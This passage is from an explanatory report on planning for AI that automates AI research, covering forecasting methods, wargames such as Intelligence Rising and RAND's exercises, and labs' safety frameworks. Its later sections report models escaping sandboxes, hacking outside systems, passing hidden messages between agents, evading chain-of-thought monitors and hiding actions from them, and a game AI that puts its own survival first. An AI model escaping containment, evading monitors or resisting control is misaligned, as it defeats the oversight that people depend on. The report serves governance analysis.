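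Risk analysts sometimes add a category called "other" so that the likelihoods add up to 100%. Derbyshire and colleagues point out that people can still be surprised by what is in it. The planner still has to try to move possibilities out of "other" and into the named futures. The futures also must not overlap. Anthropic's second future could turn into its third, so a planner would have to fix a date before dividing 100% between them.

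### What does "not likely" mean?

Suppose a precaution costs 2 and would prevent a loss of 20. It is worth its cost if the probability of the loss is above 10%, because 10% of 20 is 2. Someone who calls the loss "not likely" could mean 5%, in which case the precaution isn't worth it, or 30%, in which case it is. If the precaution works only half the time, the threshold rises to 20%, and "not likely" could still mean a probability above or below it.

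People differ widely in how they read such phrases. In 1951, American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on this wording what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Readers may still misread likelihood terms that have official definitions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90%. In experiments by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues, readers typically took the phrase to mean a much lower probability, even with the definitions in front of them. Their interpretations were closer to the official one when the numerical range appeared next to the phrase.

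Vague words also discard information that forecasters have. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) analyzed 888,328 forecasts from the tournament that had tested scenario training. Rounding the forecasters' numbers to the broad categories that phrases like "likely" represent consistently made the forecasts less accurate. The questions had clear answers and fairly short deadlines, so a precise probability for AI research in 2035 may contain much less information.

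The precision of a likelihood should depend on how much the forecaster knows. Kandlikar, Risbey and Dessai (2005), in *Representing and communicating deep uncertainty in climate-change assessments*, suggest matching the form of a statement to the level of understanding behind it. An expert who knows a great deal can give a full set of probabilities, while one who knows less might give a range or say only that something is likely to rise. A range of 5% to 40% for full recursive self-improvement by some date would look less impressive than a single figure, but it would show readers how little the forecaster knows. It would also be enough to settle some decisions, such as whether to take a precaution that is worthwhile at any probability above 2%.

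### Plans that do tolerably well everywhere

In robust decision making, a method developed largely at RAND, analysts consider likelihood last. They start with a plan, run it through many possible futures on a computer and look for the conditions in which it fails. They then change the plan to cope with those conditions and test it again. Normally, analysts first agree on how likely each future is and then choose the plan with the best average result. *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process* (Popper, 2022) proposes building security policy around robust decision making.

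One common measure is regret, meaning how much worse a plan turns out than the best plan for the future that arrives. In 1973, Wack's team was convinced that an oil shock was coming, but added two "phantom" scenarios in which it came 5 or 15 years late, to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too soon.

The fictional lab could use regret to decide how much computing power to reserve for checks, given that AI might take over most of its research next year. Its four scenarios need reserves of 2%, 8%, 12% and 48%. Suppose each percentage point that sits idle costs the lab 1 unit, because it could have used the computing power for training. Each missing point costs 3 units, because models go unchecked or wait in a queue. The lab can also pay 4 units for an arrangement that lets it move another 38% of its computing power to checks within days. The regret for each plan, compared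 with a reserve of exactly the right size, is:

| Plan | "Routine" | "Long audit" | "Fast lane" | "Backlog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reserve of 10% | 8 | 2 | 6 | 114 |
| Fixed reserve of 48% | 46 | 40 | 36 | 0 |
| Reserve of 10%, with the arrangement | 12 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The plan with the arrangement is never far from the best. Its highest regret is 12, compared with 46 and 114 for the other two plans, so managers who disagree about how fast AI research will go could still all support it.

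The lab still needs to know something about the probabilities, but much less than before. The plain 10% reserve beats the plan with the arrangement by 4 units in "Routine" and "Long audit", and loses to it by 110 in "Backlog". Even if "Fast lane" were impossible, the plain reserve would be the better choice only if the probability of "Backlog" were below about 3.5%. A manager who opposes the arrangement therefore has to argue that "Backlog" is less likely than that, which is easier to debate than whether "Backlog" is plausible.

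If the arrangement isn't available, perhaps because the lab has promised all its other computing power to customers, the lab has to choose between the two fixed reserves. The larger one is the better choice if the probability of "Backlog" is above about 25%. Managers who put that probability at 10% would choose differently from managers who put it at 40%, and robust planning would not settle their disagreement.

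The method also depends on which futures the analysts include. If they added a scenario in which checks needed 90% of the lab's computing power, every plan in the table would fail badly, and the lab would be under pressure to commit a great deal to a future that might be absurd. Somebody has to judge that scenario too unlikely to matter before leaving it out. The analysts also have to judge how bad each outcome would be. A lab that considered an unchecked model no worse than an idle chip would find the 10% reserve much more attractive.

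### Turning a scenario into questions

When a decision does depend on the odds, planners can estimate them better by breaking a scenario into questions that will soon have answers. In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) propose attaching a cluster of such questions to each scenario and having forecasters put probabilities on the answers. They combine the two methods because they think scenarios give too broad a view of the future to act on and forecasts give too narrow a view.

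They use four scenarios that RAND wrote for China in 2050, from "Triumphant China" to "Imploding China". Nobody can score a forecast about 2050 for decades. But if China were heading for the triumphant scenario, some nearer-term events would become more likely, so they ask about those. One question was whether China's economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023 (it grew by about 5%). Others were whether China would control a disputed island by the end of 2020, and when its state television would overtake Voice of America among African audiences.

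Each question has to be so clear that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. "Will I fall in love?" is too vague, but "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" is clear enough. The questions should also differ from one another, so that no single event counts for too much. People are bad at judging which events matter while they are happening. Scoblic and Tetlock cite an analysis of nearly two million American diplomatic cables from the 1970s, which found that diplomats often misjudged the historical importance of the events they reported.

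*Integrated Strategic Forecasting* (Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman, 2026), a joint project of RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus, turns the idea into a procedure. A team writes scenarios, identifies the forces behind each one and the signals those forces would produce, and turns the signals into forecasting questions. It keeps the most informative questions. As forecasts change and questions are answered, the team revises the scenarios and briefs decision-makers.

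For the fictional lab's choice between two fixed reserves, the cluster for "Backlog" could include these questions:

- Will the lab finish two new models less than 60 days apart before 31 March?
- Will any single check use more than 3% of the year's computing power before 30 June?
- Will AI systems design more than half of the lab's training experiments in May?

Suppose the managers initially give "Backlog" a probability of 10%. They think the answer to the first question has a 60% chance of being "yes" if the lab is heading for "Backlog", and a 15% chance if it isn't. Out of 1,000 cases, 100 are "Backlog" and produce 60 "yes" answers, while the other 900 produce 135. If the answer is "yes", the probability of "Backlog" is therefore 60 out of 195, or about 31%. That is above the 25% threshold, so the lab should switch to the larger reserve.

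The forecast is useful even before the answer is known. At the start, the managers' figures imply a 19.5% chance of a "yes". If good forecasters raise this to 50% in February, the probability of "Backlog" rises to about 18%. This isn't yet enough to justify the larger reserve, but the lab could start working out how to free the computing power. Scoblic and Tetlock consider this early warning the main advantage over older indicator systems, in which people react only after an event has happened.

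The figures of 60% and 15% that link the answers to the scenario are guesses, and nobody can score them the way the lab can score its forecasts. If a "yes" were just as likely without "Backlog", the answer would not be evidence for or against the scenario, however well people forecast it. The lab should write these figures down before the answers arrive, or its managers may decide afterwards that the evidence supports whatever they already wanted to do.

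Forecasting also works badly for the kind of change that matters most here. Scoblic and Tetlock admit that even the best forecasters do little better than random guessing when they look three to five years ahead. *Limits of Prediction*, an article published by the CIA, compares even the most seasoned analysts forecasting wholly new developments to people throwing darts. Questions that cover a shorter period avoid some of this problem, but the period has to shrink as research speeds up.

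### When to give a number

A department can test whether its AI policy would survive "Take-Off" without knowing how likely "Take-Off" is, so the British government's decision to leave out likelihoods is reasonable for that purpose. But if the test reveals a weakness that would cost a billion pounds to fix, ministers have to weigh the fix against other uses of the money. For that they need an estimate of how likely the scenario is, and if the experts haven't supplied one, ministers will use their own without saying so.

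A likelihood is most useful when it is attached to a dated event that people could check and is conditional on a stated policy. Clark's estimate is for a dated, checkable event, but the policy it assumes is less clear, and a pause in AI development would presumably lower the odds. A lab's managers would learn more from two estimates, one assuming every lab carries on and one assuming they slow down.

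A likelihood misleads readers when they trust it more than the forecaster's record justifies. In Tetlock's early research, events that experts had called 100% certain happened only 80% of the time, and those experts were studying politics, where there was plenty of history to learn from. Nobody has a record of forecasting recursive self-improvement. A lab that uses likelihoods should ask several people for separate estimates and show its managers the spread as well as the average. If every estimate falls on the same side of the lab's threshold for acting, the lab can decide without waiting for the forecasters to agree. If the estimates fall on both sides, the lab should look for a cheaper or more flexible plan before asking for more forecasts.

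## What have exercises about advanced AI shown?

Exercises about advanced AI have shown that governments lack the information, powers and plans they would want in a crisis. They have shown much less about how a race to build advanced AI would unfold, because their designers decided much of that in advance. Only one of the main public exercises focuses on automated AI research. No frontier lab, lab board or government has published an exercise on recursive self-improvement.

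### Racing to build it

Intelligence Rising, a game developed by researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and elsewhere, has the longest record of these exercises. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. The games averaged four to five hours.

In the game, two teams play governments (the United States and China) and two play technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. A team can take two policy actions per turn, such as signing a treaty or hacking a rival, and it decides what its AI researchers work on. The teams choose without knowing what the others have chosen, and they can keep some choices secret. A facilitator then works out what happens. Games often end with one or more teams building AI that would change society as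 much as farming or the steam engine did, and a dice roll partly determines whether that AI is safe.

When research was public, the companies in these games almost always raced each other. They tended to spend a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, but neglected it themselves until near the end of the game. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing first. The best outcomes came when teams recognised the danger early, built trust over several years and signed agreements with strict verification, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues.

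No team delayed releasing the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. Ignorance doesn't explain this, since most of the players in at least 10 games worked in AI development or governance. Another five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI.

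The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, runs an exercise centered on AI that improves itself. The AI researcher Steven Adler describes a session with about a dozen players. One played the US president, another played a chief of staff, and a third represented everyone working on AI safety. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, and AI advanced at the pace described in *AI 2027*.

Adler played the AI, which got better at training its successors as the rounds went by. A dice roll determined its values. It wasn't evil, but it would choose its own survival over doing right by humanity if the two conflicted. Adler admits that a real superintelligence would probably have planned better than any human player could, so the later rounds may make a rogue AI look easier to stop than it would be.

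### Crises for governments

RAND runs a series of exercises called "Day After AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task as well as a person. According to RAND's Rich Girven, the team had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios by October 2025, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of sessions.

The sessions last two hours and need no preparation. In each one, 10 to 16 people discuss a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, usually as members of the committee that advises the US president on national security. They recommend a response, learn that the situation has changed, and recommend another. RAND's analysts then search the notes for judgements that players found hard to make and for abilities and plans they wished they had.

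In Two Moonshots, an exercise RAND ran six times, American intelligence agencies report that China will spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claims to have reached it already and asks the government for help. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found in *Infinite Potential* that players struggled to judge whether either claim was credible. Players who mainly feared falling behind China wanted to speed up American progress or hold back China's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

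Robot Insurgency begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible until a week later, when it turns out to be the work of uncontrolled AI agents that are spreading around the world. Another report titled *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions in which the right response depended on who was to blame. If China had launched the attack, players considered it an act of war and wanted to deter China from moving on Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help to lock down networks. They thought it would be very difficult to do both.

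RAND also ran a scenario called Cyber Surprise six times and another, Viral Uplift, ten times with 119 participants. In Viral Uplift, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI. It causes a pandemic while several countries and groups race to acquire similar weapons. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report in a third *Infinite Potential* paper that players disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. The players most wanted better biological surveillance and early warning.

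RAND's European branch ran the format with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, 15 to 20 of whom played Cabinet members in each session. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a crisis in which criminals use a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks on a huge scale. The government had funded FlowGPT's developer and publicly backed it, so acting against the company would mean admitting a mistake. In the second half of the exercise, a rival releases an equally capable model that anyone can download, and the government loses what leverage it had.

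### Who was missing?

Hardly any of these exercises involved the people who would decide whether to let AI take over a lab's research.

| Exercise | Who played | Whose decisions they made | Role of automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Mostly students, trainees, researchers and think tanks | Two governments and two companies | In the background |
| AI Futures Project | People with experience in fields such as AI and national security | The US president, the AI itself and others | Central |
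| Two Moonshots | Included experienced policymakers | US government | Not the main subject |
| Robot Insurgency | 17 current or former officials and 33 analysts | US government | None |
| Viral Uplift | Officials, analysts and specialists | US government | None |
| RAND Europe | Senior officials | National Cabinets | None |

AI companies arranged only four of the 43 games of Intelligence Rising. In most of the others, outsiders had to guess how a company's leaders would behave. In Two Moonshots, the company that claims to have built AGI is part of the scenario, so no player decides whether it should continue. None of the published accounts describes anyone playing a lab's board.

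Executives from AI companies do take part in exercises on other subjects. In April 2026, 14 senior executives from companies including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft spent half a day at the Pentagon, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) reports that they worked through an imaginary crisis in the Indo-Pacific and advised the Army on which automated cyber defences to buy. *Red Kraken*, from the think tank CSIS, describes an exercise in which members of two congressional committees played the American side in a cyber crisis and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine played Beijing. Both exercises show that powerful, busy people will make time to take part, but neither was about automated AI research.

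The nearest thing to a government exercise on recursive self-improvement is the workshop behind the Canadian scenarios, co-hosted by the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister. Cass-Beggs and da Mota included a path on which AI progress accelerates, possibly because AI automates its own research, and a faster one that leads to superintelligence. But the workshop was for discussing the scenarios and their implications for national security, so it didn't test whether anyone could make a decision in time. Clark's Anthropic Institute has called for a "fire drill", but neither it nor any lab has published the results of one. Labs may have held such exercises privately. If so, outsiders can't learn from them or check whether the labs fixed what went wrong.

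An exercise that brings in officials only once the company announces AGI starts too late, as Cygnus did. It leaves out the decisions that matter most for recursive self-improvement, because a lab would make them before any government had a crisis to respond to. An exercise could instead have a lab's real research director, security chief and board members respond to the request in "Backlog" to use unchecked models inside the company, which would show who has the power to refuse.

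*Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) draws partly on five more RAND exercises about what businesses and civil society could do. It recommends that frontier labs set up formal routes for escalating concerns about risk. An exercise would be a cheap way to test whether such a route works when a model is due for release the next day.

### Findings about the game

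The results of a game often reflect its designers' assumptions. In most games of Intelligence Rising, governments fell behind the companies and spent their turns reacting to problems. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. So the result is weak evidence that real governments would fall behind, though many people have independent reasons to expect it.

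The designers also made AI progress faster in the game than in their own median forecasts, to show players that it could be faster than they expected. Actual progress since then has been closer to the game's pace than to those forecasts. This makes the game more realistic, but the designers set the pace, so the players didn't discover it. Similarly, playing the AI Futures Project's exercise can't show people how fast AI would improve itself, because the pace comes from *AI 2027*.

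Other results depend on what the players chose. No rule stopped teams from delaying the release of dangerous AI, so the fact that none did is some evidence of how real developers would act, though it's hard to know how much. Players may have been less willing to wait than real executives because the game has victory conditions and they face no real danger if their AI wipes out humanity. A team that waited might also have spent an afternoon playing without finding out how the story ended. On the other hand, real executives would have billions of dollars at stake and real rivals, so they could be even less willing to wait. The designers could test whether wanting to see the ending affected teams' choices by promising an extra turn to any team that delays and seeing whether more teams do so.

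Players' choices can also reflect the players more than the people they portray. Teams playing China's government usually took safety at least as seriously as the American teams did, but most players came from the United States and Europe. Even American players found it hard to switch between playing presidents of different parties. Yet the three facilitators say they have become more accepting of the idea that China might "win" the race, especially if an agreement protected Western countries' autonomy. They have a separate argument for this, that losing a race is better than a global catastrophe. But if watching Westerners play a responsible China also influenced them, that influence wasn't based on any evidence about China.

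These three facilitators helped design Intelligence Rising, ran the games and wrote the paper about them, all of which they acknowledge as limitations. They also compared notes between games, so their impressions aren't independent. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games and relied heavily on memory for the rest. People remember dramatic games, such as one with a Chinese attack on the last turn, better than uneventful ones in which everyone cooperated.

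RAND keeps better records, because a notetaker attends every session. But its format is almost certain to find gaps, because analysts search the notes for abilities and plans that players wanted, and almost any group in a frightening crisis will want more of both. RAND could check this by running the same format on a crisis that the United States handles well, such as an ordinary hurricane, and counting the gaps players report.

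The scenario also influences which gaps players notice. Players who faced a virus asked for biological surveillance, while those who faced a mysterious cyberattack asked for ways to trace cyberattacks. Single scenarios swayed the experts in the freight workshops too. So a government shouldn't decide between disease surveillance and cyber defence by comparing how strongly players in two different exercises felt about each.

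Players don't have to live with the consequences of their advice, so drastic action is easy to recommend. In Robot Insurgency, their ideas for fighting the rogue AI ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. They asked how their emergency measures would affect the economy and society, but they couldn't find out by playing. A real president would also have to consider that hospitals could lose power and voters' phones could stop working.

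### Gaps in information and authority

The designers have a good reply to many of these criticisms. Girven says the RAND series aims to prepare rather than predict. Smith and colleagues argue that the effects of AGI are too uncertain for governments to manage mainly by passing laws in advance, so policy will probably develop through crises. An exercise can then be useful even if its scenario never happens, because it shows officials what they could not do.

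Some of what players found holds however fast AI advances. In all four sessions of Robot Insurgency, players wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could. It would have needed help from the companies that made and ran the machines, some of them abroad, and players didn't know of a way to arrange this quickly. They also wanted a back channel to China for discussing rogue AI, and pointed out that it would be hard to set up during the crisis.

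The European officials found that they had no agreed threshold for when an AI incident becomes a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also had no trustworthy way to assess FlowGPT independently and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. A government would have the same problem finding out whether a lab had automated its research, and the lab might not want to disclose it.

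Such findings still need to be checked. A plan may exist even if the players don't know of it, and two thirds of the players in Robot Insurgency were analysts rather than current or former officials. In one session, nine of the 12 were junior analysts. Checking is easy, because someone can ask the responsible department for its plan the next day. It would also be useful to learn that a plan exists but senior officials have never heard of it.

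A gap is also more believable when it appears in several different scenarios. Players couldn't verify a company's claims in Two Moonshots, couldn't analyse the AI agents quickly in Robot Insurgency, and couldn't assess FlowGPT in Europe. Outside the exercises, *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners, who agreed that the US government lacks a dedicated, independent capacity to test AI systems. They named speed of response as the biggest gap in defending against threats from AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, supported the survey, and some respondents may have played these games. Even so, four groups noticed much the same problem, and RAND's format can't explain why it came up in the survey.

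The follow-up to these exercises is less encouraging. The RAND reports identify what is missing but don't show that anyone has since supplied it. Smith and colleagues leave the job to "the U.S. government or other actors", so no one in particular is responsible for it, as with the actions recommended after Exercise Alice. Similarly, according to the survey's foreword, practitioners have reached the right judgement about AI but their institutions haven't acted on it.

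Smith and colleagues plan a more informative follow-up, in which new groups face the same crisis but already have some of the abilities earlier players asked for, such as a quick way to trace the attack. This could show which of those abilities would help. The same approach would also work for testing thresholds agreed in advance, which the European officials requested. Half the groups could start with a threshold and half without one, and observers could time how long each group takes to act. If the groups with a threshold spend just as long arguing about whether FlowGPT has crossed it, the officials need to improve their measurements before working on the plan.

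## What have labs and governments committed to do when AI automates AI research?

OpenAI has promised to stop developing any model that can fully automate AI research until it has worked out which safeguards such a model needs, a stronger commitment than Anthropic's. California and the European Union regulate frontier AI, but neither sets a speed of AI research at which a lab must slow down. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models twice in 2026 because of security failures and one model's hacking ability, not because a model had crossed a threshold for self-improvement.

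### OpenAI's promise to halt

Labs make these commitments in safety frameworks, published policies in which they state what safeguards each capability requires. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for self-improvement, High and Critical. A model reaches High when it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. OpenAI must then meet a stricter security standard.

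OpenAI defines its Critical threshold as fully automated AI research, and either of two signs is enough to meet it. The early sign is an AI agent that does research better than human scientists. The late sign is that developing a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, and that this pace lasts for several months. OpenAI's example is getting from o1 to o3, two of its earlier models, in four weeks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

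OpenAI makes this decision itself. A Safety Advisory Group of its leaders recommends what to do, senior management can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the result.

OpenAI can also change the rules. Until April 2025, self-improvement was part of a broader category that included a model's ability to act alone and copy itself. OpenAI then made it a separate category, arguing that a rapid rise in capability would be hard to track and perhaps impossible to undo. In August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting the framework again. Most of the framework dates to 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In November OpenAI was still assessing new models against the High and Critical thresholds.

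The April 2025 revision also made OpenAI's promises depend partly on its rivals. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if another lab had already released a similar one. It had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". OpenAI says it would first confirm that the danger had changed, and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment.

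This exception matters less for self-improvement than for biological weapons because it is about release, and a lab can use a model for its own research without releasing it. The promise to halt development is therefore the important one. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI hadn't yet specified what safeguards a Critical model would need. The halt lasts until OpenAI specifies them, so OpenAI also decides when it ends.

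### Is the threshold too late?

In May 2026, a LessWrong post called *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* made three main objections to the Critical threshold.

It argued that the threshold would be crossed too late. If research has to run at five times the 2024 pace for several months, a lab could make about three years of progress before it had to stop. Seven months at that pace, for example, is 35 months of progress.

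Another objection in the post is that OpenAI evaluates itself. When OpenAI assessed its GPT-5.5 model, self-improvement was the only category of danger for which it used no external evaluators. The threshold is also hard to measure, because OpenAI doesn't define a "generational" improvement or say how many months "several" means.

The post proposed instead to halt when AI can complete, half of the time, tasks that would take a person two months. METR already estimates the length of such tasks, and an independent body would decide when a model had reached the threshold. A commenter listed reasons to stop immediately. The reply was that stopping immediately would be ideal, but a future threshold is easier to accept politically.

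The objection about lateness applies only to the late sign, which is research running at five times the old pace for months. A superhuman research agent could appear well before that, and OpenAI would then have to halt. But OpenAI gives no test for recognising such an agent, and a lab with a strong reason to carry on could always find something that human scientists still do better. So the lack of outside evaluators is probably the most serious of the three problems. OpenAI doesn't appear to have replied to the post.

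### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

According to the same post, Anthropic's threshold is double the pace of progress, and OpenAI's is five times the pace. The two companies may calculate these figures differently, but at the 1.7x speed-up that Lifland and colleagues estimated, Anthropic is close to its own threshold and would be far from OpenAI's.

Crossing the threshold for automated research would have a much smaller effect at Anthropic, though. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, lists what the company has committed to do regardless of what its competitors do. At this threshold, Anthropic will "pursue" the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals in security, alignment and other areas that it calls "ambitious but achievable". Anthropic could therefore miss these goals without breaking its commitment or slowing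 its research.

Anthropic's earlier policy was stricter. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy or even store a model that had passed a threshold only with the required safeguards in place. Anthropic replaced this approach in February 2026, explaining that it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). The new policy separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, includes an appendix on commitments that relate to competitors, and provides for regular risk reports that outsiders will review.

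The change has some merit. A lab that promises to stop alone, and expects its rivals to carry on, will be tempted to rewrite the promise just before it has to keep it. A more modest promise might last. But Anthropic has kept revising its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The third version took effect on 24 February 2026, and the policy had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, which makes five versions in less than five months. Most of these revisions may have been small, but a government that based its plans on the February wording would have had to recheck them about once a month.

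The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework also has two thresholds for AI research. A model crosses the first when people use it to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It crosses the second when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. The framework calls for tighter security at both thresholds, and the company planned to review the safety of such models before using them widely inside Google. Neither threshold has a number, so Google has to judge for itself what "substantially" means.

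### The August pause

OpenAI's pauses began after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills on computers that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), says the models reached the internet through an internal service that OpenAI used to bring in software components. They also wrote files to this service to pass messages between agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot".

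OpenAI had a second reason to worry on 7 August, when it concluded it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company responded to the break-in. OpenAI immediately stopped all research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restarted them one by one as it made each safer. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

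Other work was still on hold on 18 August. A significant number of Astra's training runs and tests had yet to be moved to more secure computers, and OpenAI moved safety research first. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was also on hold. In the meantime, the company experimented on a smaller scale and looked for more evidence that its models behaved as intended, but it didn't say how much evidence would be enough.

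OpenAI also introduced something close to a trigger. Automated monitors would watch its models, and the goal was to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. Staff would then have 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm and would be expected to pause the run if they couldn't. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. That is twice the share the fictional lab set aside for all its checks, although the two figures aren't directly comparable.

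Part of the monitoring depends on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. According to research by Anthropic and others, this reasoning is not always an accurate account of what the model is trying to do (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company was aware of the risk and had designed its training to keep models from learning to lie in their chain of thought.

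Anthropic didn't pause. It told Axios that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might make a pause necessary. That claim is hard to accept without outside evidence, because Anthropic has admitted that its agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations.

### The September pause

Soon after OpenAI introduced its new rule, an incident on 20 September tested it. A research model working on a training task that involved searching for information found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into addresses. The model used the gap to send a question to an outside chatbot.

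The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the run should then have shut down automatically but didn't. It continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. Under the August rule, staff should have paused it about 45 minutes after the model first got out, so they were roughly two hours late. The escaped model did little harm by asking a chatbot a question, but a model with Astra's hacking skills could do a lot of harm in two hours.

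OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It decided to restart only after confirming that its repairs worked and finishing a new round of attacks on its own defences. It would not resume training the model that got out, and planned to train a new one from scratch.

For the attacks, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a tool that much of the web uses to compress data. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company fixed the flaws in its defences before it restarted training. OpenAI also added two independent layers of protection against the kind of leak the model had used.

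These were sensible conditions, but OpenAI alone decided that it had met them, and it issued its statement about the restart three weeks later. Around the same time, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published the results of a trial review from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood had not checked this.

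### A faster way to stop

OpenAI has since built a central system for stopping its research models. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system is connected to every research job that runs a model and can cut off the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. It acts on the computers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into an experiment. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay, which arises because those computers store their permission to run for a short time. If the system itself breaks down, the models also stop.

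This is a big improvement on two and a half hours, and a lab that can stop in 35 seconds can't object to triggers on the grounds that stopping is too difficult. But the 35 seconds start only once a person or program has decided to stop. OpenAI has automated that decision for one kind of event. If the monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, they alert the security team and stop the job.

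No such rule exists for the pace of research. If OpenAI's models began producing a new generation every four weeks, Control Room would have no reason to act until the Safety Advisory Group had met, management had taken its advice and someone had ordered Control Room to act.

In November, OpenAI set out stricter rules for the whole life of a model, which its document *Managing frontier AI risk* divides into research, internal use and release. A model needs to pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next. Internal use is a large step because staff then let the model work with the company's source code, internal messages and the internet. Before allowing internal use, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can follow what it is doing.

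This review would apply to the research director in "Backlog", who wants to use unchecked models inside the company. Models would also queue up for this review. The faster a lab produces new models, the more it gains from a quick review, and the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee that oversee these decisions are both part of OpenAI.

### What happened when models crossed a threshold

Neither pause involved a self-improvement threshold. In August, OpenAI mentioned "rapid progress in our internal research" as one reason its safety work had become more urgent, but the only threshold it cited was for cybersecurity. A network configuration mistake caused the September pause.

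The cybersecurity case is still useful because OpenAI's framework prescribes the same response to a Critical model in cybersecurity as in self-improvement, which is to halt development until the company has specified good enough safeguards. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach Critical. It had already been acting on that possibility for more than three weeks, pausing some of Astra's training and continuing the rest under tighter security. By November it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which is also Critical for cybersecurity.

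OpenAI can argue that it followed its framework, since it worked out new safeguards before continuing. It did pause, and says the pause was costly. But the episode suggests that in practice "halt further development" means a partial stop of a few weeks while the company improves its security. That might be enough for hacking, where better security helps. If AI were improving itself five times faster than people used to improve it, a few weeks would be a long time, and nobody knows which safeguards the company would need to specify.

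GPT-6.2 Astra also crossed a self-improvement threshold. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which quotes OpenAI's safety report, it is the first model the company has released that reaches High. This doesn't rule out that a model used only internally reached High earlier. OpenAI increased its monitoring, checked how well the model's behaviour matched its intentions, and released it. The framework allowed this, since High requires better security but not a pause.

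Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, credits OpenAI for admitting that the model had reached High, but doubts that the company's precautions would be enough if they really mattered. OpenAI itself found that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading the monitors that read its chain of thought, which supports his doubt.

### Laws in force

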